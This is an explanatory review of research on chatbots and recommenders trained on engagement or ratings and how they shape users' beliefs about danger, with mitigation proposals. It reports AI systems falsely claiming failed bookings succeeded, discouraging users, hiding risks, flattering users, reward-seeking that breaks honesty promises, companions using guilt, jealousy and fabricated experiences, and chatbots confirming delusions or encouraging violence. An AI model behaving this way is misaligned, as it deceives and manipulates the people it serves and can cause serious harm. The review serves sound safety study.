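Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only slightly.

They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried several versions, including one with stricter scoring and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter caught much of the bad behaviour, but the chatbot could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained.

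In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. A judge can easily recognise a false claim about a booking, but a discouraging question about the weather looks like ordinary helpfulness.

As a simplified example, suppose that after a failed booking, 90% of a chatbot's replies admit the error, 8% falsely claim success and 2% raise doubts about the trip. Users give a thumbs-up to 10% of the admissions, 90% of the false claims and 60% of the doubts. In the next round, the chatbot produces each kind of reply in proportion to its share of those thumbs-up ratings, and so on for each later round. The filter removes all of the false claims but none of the doubts.

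| Round | False claims, no filter | Doubts, no filter | False claims, with filter | Doubts, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8% | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 41% | 7% | 0% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 9% | 0% | 44% |
| 3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 83% |

Filtering out false claims makes the doubts more common, because the only remaining alternative is honest replies, which users dislike. The numbers are invented, but the same could happen in a feed. If a company removed false crime reports but still rewarded whatever alarmed people, true but unrepresentative reports could replace them.

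Standard public tests for flattery and toxic language also revealed little, because the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place.

All of these results depend on simulated ratings. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human ratings could make a model better at misleading real evaluators about whether its answers were correct. That supports the general concern, but misleading someone about the answer to a coding question is very different from misleading them about the danger of a journey.

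### Writing to win an audience

A chatbot that writes for a crowd can learn what most people prefer, though it can't adapt to one person's weaknesses. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real news stories. A simulated audience of 20 people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two messages at a time. The models then trained on the winning messages. In the version shown in the table, they also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another language model checked the messages for harmful content.

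| Type of harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

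Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation from Qwen on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter in the same task, even as its posts became more popular.

Some of the examples concern danger. Before training, a campaign statement praised a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, and after training it warned of an assault on the Constitution by the "radical progressive left". A post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80, though the figure in the source article was at least 78. The new campaign statement makes the world seem more threatening, but the change from 78 to 80 could be careless rounding.

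El and Zou tested only the sales results on real people. People choosing between product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. El and Zou did not ask people whether reading the news posts made them more afraid.

It is also unclear whether the harmful content won the audience over. In most cases, larger gains in popularity went with larger increases in harmful content, but a livelier style could have caused both. A model that learns to add specific details will sometimes invent them. The false details would then be a side effect, and accurate ones might have worked just as well.

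### Which behaviours training makes more common

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that such side effects can occur. In a simplified training process, reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait had no effect on reward, but it became more common when it tended to accompany high-quality actions and rarer when it tended to accompany low-quality ones. Training could not make the trait more common if no action had it to begin with. Alarming language could spread this way if, for example, the posts that used it also happened to be the most specific.

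The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, gives a formula for how strongly reinforcement learning promotes a behaviour in each batch of training:

push = learning constant × share of responses that show the behaviour × their average advantage

A behaviour's advantage is how much better responses that show it score than other responses to the same prompt. In the report, a behaviour's starting frequency and advantage together predicted how it changed during training better than its starting frequency alone. Training therefore initially reinforces a behaviour that appears in one response in a thousand only a hundredth as strongly as an equally rewarding one that appears in one in ten.

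This arithmetic could favour very general strategies. Suppose a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task and uses a trick in 10% of its attempts at one of them. The trick appears in only 0.1% of all attempts. Working out what the grader rewards, and doing that, could help with every task. If the model does this in 0.1% of its attempts at each kind of task, and the advantage is the same, training would reinforce this strategy as much as the trick. If the model trained only on the task where it uses the trick, training would reinforce the trick 100 times as much as the general strategy.

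A reward-seeking model tries to work out what its grader wants and acts on it. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even when it is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) provides a more general mathematical framework, which predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks.

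Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who valued honesty, and the other described the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

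A version of the model from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's beliefs about the grader had come to matter much more. The late version already broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the main effect of the documents was that it usually kept the promise when they said that the grader rewarded honesty.

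The result may not hold for other models. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Reward-seeking would make it easier for a system to find a way to change people's beliefs. A language model that could reason about its reward might work out, without trial and error, that frightened people check the news more often. None of these studies tested this. The o3 experiments mostly used coding tasks, and the models had no users.

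### Products trained on their users' reactions

Companies have also used real people's reactions to improve chatbots. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues described how Chai, whose app offers chatbots for entertainment, made its chatbots more engaging this way. They trained a separate model on users' behaviour, such as whether people carried on talking, to predict how engaging a reply would be. The chatbot wrote several possible replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the average conversation became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%.

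This gain is far larger than the 0.021% rise in weekly retention at Kuaishou, though the products and measures are very different. It suggests that the choice of reply can strongly affect whether people return to a chatbot, which would give training a clear signal to learn from. But the system predicted engagement from past conversations and did not plan a series of replies. Longer conversations also don't show that anyone's beliefs changed, because people may have found the replies more entertaining.

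On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's standard tests looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the model.

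The explanation is consistent with the experiments by Williams and colleagues, but it comes from OpenAI itself, and several changes happened at once. The company said only that user ratings had probably amplified the problem.

According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. If Denise had told it that her street was becoming dangerous, it might have agreed and made her more afraid, but the fear would have come from her. A model that agreed with everything would also have reassured her if she had said the street was safe, whether or not she was right.

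### Whether any system has learned to make people afraid of the world

None of these studies shows a system learning to make its users believe the world is more dangerous than it is without being told to. The booking assistant's question about the weather is the closest example of a system learning to shape beliefs, while the campaign statements come closest to spreading fear. Neither study measured whether anyone perceived more risk afterward.

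None of these experiments tested whether training would lead a system to change its users' beliefs about danger, so they are only weak evidence that it would not. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender could choose only between political sources, and most of the chatbots in the other experiments would not have earned more reward by frightening users.

In one setting, training instead taught Williams and colleagues' chatbot to make a real danger seem smaller. Simulated users asked it whether to try something harmful. They gave better ratings if they went ahead, because the researchers had decided that the users would enjoy it at first. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks because this earned better ratings, and many more of the users went ahead.

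## Chatbots and companions as a person's window on the world

The chatbots in those experiments talked to simulated users, but real people already ask chatbots about danger. When Denise asks whether it is safe to walk home from the depot, the chatbot writes the answer itself, and she can't easily tell whether it is based on police figures, one news report or nothing. If she replies that someone followed a colleague last week, the chatbot writes an answer to that too, whereas a feed can only show her another post.

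Chatbots seem to be more persuasive when they can answer people's doubts. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations about political issues changed people's opinions 41% to 52% more than written messages from the same models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But chatbots' persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people argue with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief in it fell by about 20% on average.

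A chatbot may also remember earlier conversations. If Denise once mentioned a prowler, it can bring him up weeks later, so its answers can match her own life closely enough to produce resonance. The philosopher Lucy Osler argues in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) that a chatbot is both a tool for thinking, like a notebook, and a conversation partner that confirms what the person thinks. If Denise tells it her suspicions about a neighbour, it can store them as a notebook would and also agree with them.

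How close people feel to a chatbot depends on the product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users in a similar survey ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships. The Replika users may have had few close friends to begin with, so the app did not necessarily displace anyone.

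### How summaries change what readers believe

A summary can change the tone of its source without stating anything false. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Abeer Alessa and colleagues (2025) found that language models changed the sentiment of their source text in about 26% of cases. People were also 32% more likely to say they would buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself.

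The direction of such changes matters as much as how common they are. If half of the altered summaries made Denise's street sound safer and half made it sound more dangerous, her beliefs might hardly change over a year. The result for product reviews suggests that summaries consistently sound more positive than the originals. A model that summarised police reports in the same way would make people less afraid than the reports themselves would.

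Errors are a separate problem. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists check about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Newer models have since replaced those tested. Neither study measured what readers came to believe about danger.

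### Companions that compete with family and friends

Most of the evidence on beliefs comes from conversations about people the user knows. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

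Some of the companions told the user that her family or friends would not understand her, or did not deserve to hear about her problems. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion replied that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to always support her. Another woman took problems with her boyfriend to her companion because she could count on it to tell her she was right and he was wrong.

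Any one of these replies could be fair, and a friend might say the same, but hearing it every time could do harm. A person who gets this answer about her parents, then her boyfriend, then her colleagues could conclude that nobody around her is on her side. This resembles the mistrust that Gerbner's team measured with the Mean World Index, except that it concerns particular people rather than "most people".

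Other companions acted jealous. One asked a woman why she had "another man", and she started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" in their chats to calm it down. When she later went to his city, it sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. Another companion threatened suicide when its user tried to leave. A user of the app had based it on a character in a novel who has a mental illness, so the companion's description may explain the threat better than anything the model learned from engagement. Some companions encouraged outside contact. One told a young woman that she should go out and talk to people, and added that it would always be there for her.

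A companion can also make up experiences of the outside world. One woman sent hers a photograph of a place she was visiting, and it recommended a nearby restaurant. When she found the restaurant and asked how it knew, it claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. The restaurant was real, so the invented trip did no harm. But if Denise's companion claimed to have seen a man waiting outside the depot, she might well believe it as she would a witness.

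Chen and Hiniker argue that companies profit from designs that hold on to users. In one app, arguments with an AI boyfriend used up a woman's free messages, and she then had to pay for more. But Chen and Hiniker did not examine how any of the systems were trained. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, discuss companions that jealously discourage contact with other people. They list several possible causes of harmful traits, including training for engagement, models copying jealousy from human writing, and designers wanting a believable character. Chen and Hiniker's interviews can't show which of these explanations is right. They also can't show how common the behaviour is, because some of the 16 participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, and all of them chose which chats to share.

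Tests with simulated users give a better idea of how chatbots in general respond. In *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a language model played people who gradually became more attached to a chatbot and dependent on it, over up to 12 exchanges. Six of eight leading models encouraged this significantly more than in ordinary conversations with the same simulated people. The scores partly reflected whether the chatbot accepted being a substitute for human relationships. Models from the same company behaved alike, which suggests that training choices matter. The size of the effects is uncertain, because the two language models that scored the conversations gave opposite results in 10 of 24 comparisons.

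### Messages sent when users say goodbye

Companion apps can also pressure people to stay in a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion, and say goodbye. The companion replied to 37% of 1,200 farewells with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies appealed to guilt, some hinted at a secret, and some described the character grabbing the user's arm.

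*I exist solely for you, remember?* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that five of the six companies' apps used manipulative farewells. The researchers had predicted that Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would be the exception. Companion apps can therefore be built without these tactics.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies to a goodbye increased people's activity afterwards, such as sending messages, by up to 14 times. People usually write very little after saying goodbye, so 14 times as much may still be only a few messages. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the increase. The same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, the same trade-off between longer visits and deletions as in Denise's neighbourhood app.

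These tactics don't require the user to believe anything false about the outside world. That weakens the argument that systems learn to shape users' beliefs, which assumes that no easier strategy earns as much engagement. Persuading Denise that her friends are against her could take months, while "before you go, there's something I want to tell you" works within seconds. The audit also doesn't establish whether designers wrote the tactics, training rewarded them, or the models learned them from fiction.

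### Delusional spirals and longer conversations

In some conversations, a user's false beliefs grow more elaborate over hundreds of messages. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label each message for 28 kinds of content.

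Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told the user that he or his ideas had great significance. Most of the delusions were not about danger. Nine of the 19 users had pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether the AI was conscious. Only three felt that someone was watching them.

Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot sent one claiming to be conscious. If these messages caused people to keep talking, training a chatbot to lengthen conversations could lead it to produce more of them.

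But the link could easily arise in other ways. Someone who is lonely or already in love with the chatbot will write romantic messages and talk for longer. Long conversations also give romance more time to develop. The statistical method does not remove this second problem, because it controls for the fraction of the conversation completed when a message was sent. At the halfway point, 10 messages remain in a 20-message conversation and 100 remain in a 200-message one. If people declared love only in the longer conversations, those declarations would predict ten times as many remaining messages, even if they had no effect on how long people talked.

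Moore and colleagues say that their results are correlations and call for research on causation. Their sample also contains only people who came to harm. Without logs from similar people who did not come to harm, nobody can tell whether flattery and romance are more common in conversations that end badly.

The chatbots' replies to violent thoughts are disturbing, regardless of why the conversations continued. Users expressed a wish to hurt others in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only about one in six of these cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33%.

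### Who influences whom

A chatbot that agrees with a delusion may be strengthening it or merely repeating it. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people, collected in the same research project, to compare these possibilities. Their model predicts whether each message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it. In simplified form:

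log-odds of a delusional message = speaker's usual level + Σ (strength of influence × what remains of it)

The sum covers earlier messages from both sides. Each delusional message adds some influence, which then fades at a constant rate. The table shows how much is left after one, two and three further turns, calculated from the model's average estimates.

| Direction of influence | At first | After 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 3 turns |
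|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

At full strength, one delusional message from a typical user raised the chance that the chatbot's message was delusional from about 7% to 96%. A delusional message from the chatbot raised the chance that the user's message was delusional from about 5% to 15%. The user's influence on the chatbot was much stronger at first, but by the third turn the chatbot's influence on the user was larger. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest. Once it had endorsed an idea, it tended to keep endorsing it.

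A model in which the user and the chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but it shows only that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's. Suppose Denise becomes convinced that her neighbour is following her but mentions it only vaguely. The chatbot infers what she means and says it outright, and her next message is more explicit. The chatbot's reply would predict her message even if she would have written it anyway. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that only an experiment could settle whether the chatbot influences the user, and that deliberately feeding people's delusions would be unethical.

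### How often chatbots confirm false beliefs

Logs from people who came to harm can't show how common such conversations are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. The researchers looked for what they call reality distortion potential, meaning that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs. In severe cases, the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information.

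Severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, about one in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. The same people may account for many of them, so the rate doesn't measure the share of users affected.

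The distortions were most often about what other people were thinking or feeling. Chatbots usually produced them by agreeing with what the user already believed, or by claiming to know things that nobody could know from a chat. They rarely invented facts. In one group of severe cases, users described coincidences and technical glitches as evidence that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. The chatbot responded with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users' theories became more elaborate.

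Some of the people who adopted such beliefs ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended. These beliefs are closer to a mean world belief than anything in the feed experiments, because users came to see people around them as enemies.

The system that rated the conversations could not check what had happened outside them. Some people do have a stalker or a dishonest partner, and a chatbot that agrees with them may be right. The system also rated each conversation separately, so it would miss anyone who acted on a belief and never mentioned it. The researchers therefore think their figure for adopted beliefs is probably too low.

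In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training on such ratings could therefore reward a chatbot for confirming suspicions, as it did with simulated users. The finding doesn't show that this happened to Claude. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

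### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. They lived together in Greenwich, Connecticut. That December, her estate sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its partner Microsoft for wrongful death in a California state court.

Soelberg believed that a printer in the house was a surveillance device and that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car. The estate alleges that ChatGPT endorsed these beliefs and added to them, telling him that his mother was watching him and that delivery drivers, police officers and friends were working against him. It also alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly led him to believe that he could trust nobody except ChatGPT.

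Soelberg posted hours of videos showing his chats, in which ChatGPT told him that he was not mentally ill and agreed that people were conspiring against him. The public chats do not show him discussing a plan to kill his mother. The estate says that OpenAI has refused to give it the complete record.

OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it would review the filings. It added that it was improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress and direct people to real-world support. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether the allegations were true.

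The estate's claims are allegations, not court findings, and such claims are no longer unusual. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reported in September that 30 new suits concerned a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In another case, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan to murder him. The plaintiff also accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety.

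The Adams estate's allegations about the chats, even if all true, would not establish learned belief shaping, which would require that training rewarded ChatGPT for making users distrust other people. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded agreement. Soelberg already suspected his mother, and a chatbot that agreed with whatever he wrote would have confirmed his suspicion even if it had no tendency to isolate people. This explanation fits less well with the estate's claim that ChatGPT presented itself as the only one he could trust. The complete chats might show whether he or the chatbot raised that idea first.

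### How far this resembles cultivation

Repetition matters in both cases. Gerbner's heavy viewers saw the same kinds of violence night after night, and the users in these logs read the same confirmation hundreds of times. Television and chatbots also both have more influence on people with few other sources of information. A chatbot can make this worse in a way television could not, by giving the user reasons to dismiss those sources, such as a claim that her mother is lying to her.

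But the users in these cases often already held the belief, whereas television supplied its viewers with a picture of the world. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told his Replika companion that he was an assassin, and it assured him that he was "well trained". Osler describes the companion as affirming and helping to sustain a delusion that was Chail's own.

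Mainstreaming draws heavy viewers towards a shared view, but a chatbot that agrees with everyone would push views apart across a population. It would make frightened people more frightened and reckless people more reckless, so average fear might not change even if many individuals became badly mistaken.

Careful reasoning may not protect users. Singh and colleagues cite a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues (2026) in which a chatbot's persistent agreement could lead even an ideally rational user into a delusional spiral. In the model, neither preventing the chatbot from making things up nor warning the user about flattery was enough to stop the spiral. This is consistent with Kamenica and Gentzkow's result that informed, rational people are right on average, because an accurate average can include some people who are confidently wrong.

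Denise's question about the walk home is closer to cultivation than Soelberg's conversations were. She has not decided whether the street is dangerous, so the chatbot has no belief of hers to agree with. If it tells her and everyone else who asks that the risk is slightly higher than it is, many people could become a little more afraid over several years. Sharma and colleagues' method would probably miss this, because it rates one conversation at a time and each answer could look like ordinary caution.

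## Ways to detect and prevent learned belief shaping

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests of chatbots cover single sessions, so they miss beliefs that harden over many sessions. Detecting such a shift requires asking people about their beliefs more than once. Further steps are needed to show that the shift is a means to reward rather than a side effect.

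### A test that could tell a means from a side effect

Every month, researchers could ask a random sample of an app's users how many of every 1,000 homes in their area had a burglary last year. They could compare the answers with police records and with a survey of victims, since many people never report a burglary. They would also ask people about their own risk, and those answers may change less than the answers about their area.

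The researchers would randomly assign each user to a chronological feed, a ranked feed trained with a short horizon, or a ranked feed trained with a long one. They would tell half of each group the true burglary figure and the other half an unrelated fact about the area. The table shows invented results for an area where the true figure is 10.

| Feed | Typical estimate per 1,000 homes | Minutes of use a day | Minutes of use a day among people told the true figure |
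|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Ranked, short horizon | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Ranked, long horizon | 40 | 36 | 31 |

All three groups overestimate burglary, so we learn little about training by comparing their estimates with official figures. The gap between 25 and 40 on the two ranked feeds is more informative, because those feeds differ only in their horizon. Learning the true figure removes five of the six extra minutes on the long-horizon feed, which suggests that the false belief caused most of the extra use.

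Even this pattern could be a coincidence. Long-horizon training might favour serialised crime stories because cliffhangers bring people back, and the fear that followed might also happen to increase use. To rule this out, the developers could apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for tampering by retraining the system in a simulator where nothing can change anyone's beliefs, then checking whether it still picks the crime stories. The monthly surveys would help make the simulator realistic because they record beliefs, which click records leave out.

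The trial would need about 4,360 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations between the two ranked feeds, which is half the effect of switching on X's ranking. Big platforms could easily find that many. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, describes a control group of about 10% of TikTok's users. The company withheld from this group changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A trial of frightening feeds would therefore need strict limits and a rule for stopping early.

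### Shortening the horizon

Keeping a system's planning horizon short removes the incentive to alarm a calm user, since the system counts only the next click, but it also rules out planning that benefits users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes people trust later recommendations less. A system with a horizon of one item picks clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon can learn that clickbait loses more clicks than it gains.

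A short horizon rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon to work. The paper also proves that a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to change a person if that person can change only once, can't change back, and yields more reward per step after the change than any system could earn without it. The calm user in the earlier example, who clicks more once alarmed, meets these conditions as long as alarmed users don't quit.

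A/B tests and retraining can still favour alarming items even when every model optimises only for the next click.

### Predicting shifts and penalising them

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes a way to keep training recommenders to optimize for long-term outcomes. Before releasing a new recommender, developers would predict how it will change its users and train it to avoid changes outside a range they consider safe.

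The prediction comes from a model trained on records of what people saw and chose. The model estimates a person's current preferences, and training adjusts it until those estimates explain the person's next choice. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, developers have it show items to a simulated user, and the model chooses the user's response. They add the items and the response to the user's history, then repeat.

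The safe range has two reference points. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that picked items at random, which the paper treats as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalised system then maximises the sum of three scores:

value of the items to the user as they now are + value to the user as they were at the start + value to the user as a random feed would have left them

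The researchers tested this on simulated users whose behaviour became more predictable, and so more profitable, if they came to hold certain preferences. The table gives the average totals over ten steps.

| Who judges the items | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user as they now are | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user as they were at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
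| The user as a random feed would have left them | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement, but it did so by changing people so much that they would have got nothing from what it showed them before the change. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%, to below the short-horizon system's level. The paper calls this a slight cost, but Kuaishou's engineers thought a 0.083% gain in daily use was worth reporting, so few companies would voluntarily accept a 30% loss in engagement.

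Those figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. A real company would have only its prediction model. When the researchers used their own prediction model for training, it gave the unpenalised system a total of 7.17, though the true total was 3.36. It still correctly ranked the penalised system higher. Such a model could help a company choose between two recommenders, but a high score from it would be weak evidence that either is safe. The researchers add that the method may need much more data, and more varied data, when beliefs about the world drive the changes.

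### Choosing a baseline for beliefs about danger

The paper's two reference points, a user's starting beliefs and a random feed, both work badly for perceived risk. If Denise starts out believing that 30 in 1,000 homes are burgled each year and the true figure is 10, a penalty on distance from her starting belief treats a feed that corrects her estimate to 10 the same as one that raises it to 50, because both move it by 20. A random feed isn't neutral either, because people post about prowlers and not about quiet nights.

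Unlike tastes, beliefs about danger can be compared with official figures as a baseline. A company could penalise a recommender only when its users' estimates moved further from the truth. This would work for beliefs about burglary rates but not for the belief that most strangers would cheat you, which no statistic can settle. It would also reward the system for managing what people think, so it would matter a great deal who picked the figures.

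Another option is to limit how far and how fast a system may shift people's views in any direction. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a maximum shift in preferences for any single step and a budget for the total shift, measured against a baseline that may differ with culture and stage of life. The budget matters more for cultivation, because small shifts add up. A feed that raised Denise's estimate by only half a burglary each month would take it from 10 burglaries to 40 in five years.

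### Removing the reward for changing someone's mind

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) avoids having to say which beliefs are good. It calls anything "delicate" that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political views. Its method lets the system affect delicate things but gives it no credit for reward earned by doing so. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, this removes the path to later clicks that runs through the user's hidden opinion.

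The developers score an item by the clicks it would lead to if the user's opinions developed as they would have under a default, such as a trusted older recommender or no change. In the earlier example, ten alarming items earn 4.8 expected clicks and ten neutral ones earn 4.0, because the alarming items make a calm user click more. When the developers hold the user's opinion at "calm" in the calculation, the alarming items score only 2.0, so the system shows neutral ones.

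A system trained with a path-specific objective still responds to changes it didn't cause. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the shorter path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent trained with a path-specific objective takes the longer path, but uses the shorter one if the person falls in by accident. A feed trained this way would not frighten Denise to gain clicks. But if a burglary next door frightened her, the feed would show her more stories about break-ins, because she would be more likely to click on them.

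Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate. Interests still changed, but more slowly, and the method caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed interests somewhat, because the simulation makes people more interested in whatever they see. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, moving each copy to a new audience, slowed the change at first but later increased it, apparently because it made the recommender more accurate.

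Path-specific training is therefore safe only where side effects are mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They think political views may be fairly stable, since people already hear competing arguments. Cultivation theory implies that beliefs about danger are not stable, because according to the theory, heavy viewers absorb a slanted picture whether or not anyone gains from it. The training could remove learned belief shaping, by definition, and still leave Denise almost as frightened as before.

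The method is also hard to apply, because nobody can show Denise ten alarming posts and observe what she would have clicked on if she had stayed calm. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the quantity the method maximises, so developers need a simulator or extra assumptions.

### Eight ways to judge a system that changes people

All these methods require some view of whose judgement counts when a person changes. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob never wants to see conspiracy content now, but after the change he would always want it and would be glad the system had shown it to him. The paper's model covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions, so it applies equally to Denise when she is calm and when she is frightened.

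The paper compares eight answers, some of which closely match existing practice. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning usually follow the first, and ordinary training on human feedback resembles the second.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so rewards such changes even more |
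| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views, or even push people away from them |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't help people do better than that, and may still reward bad influence |
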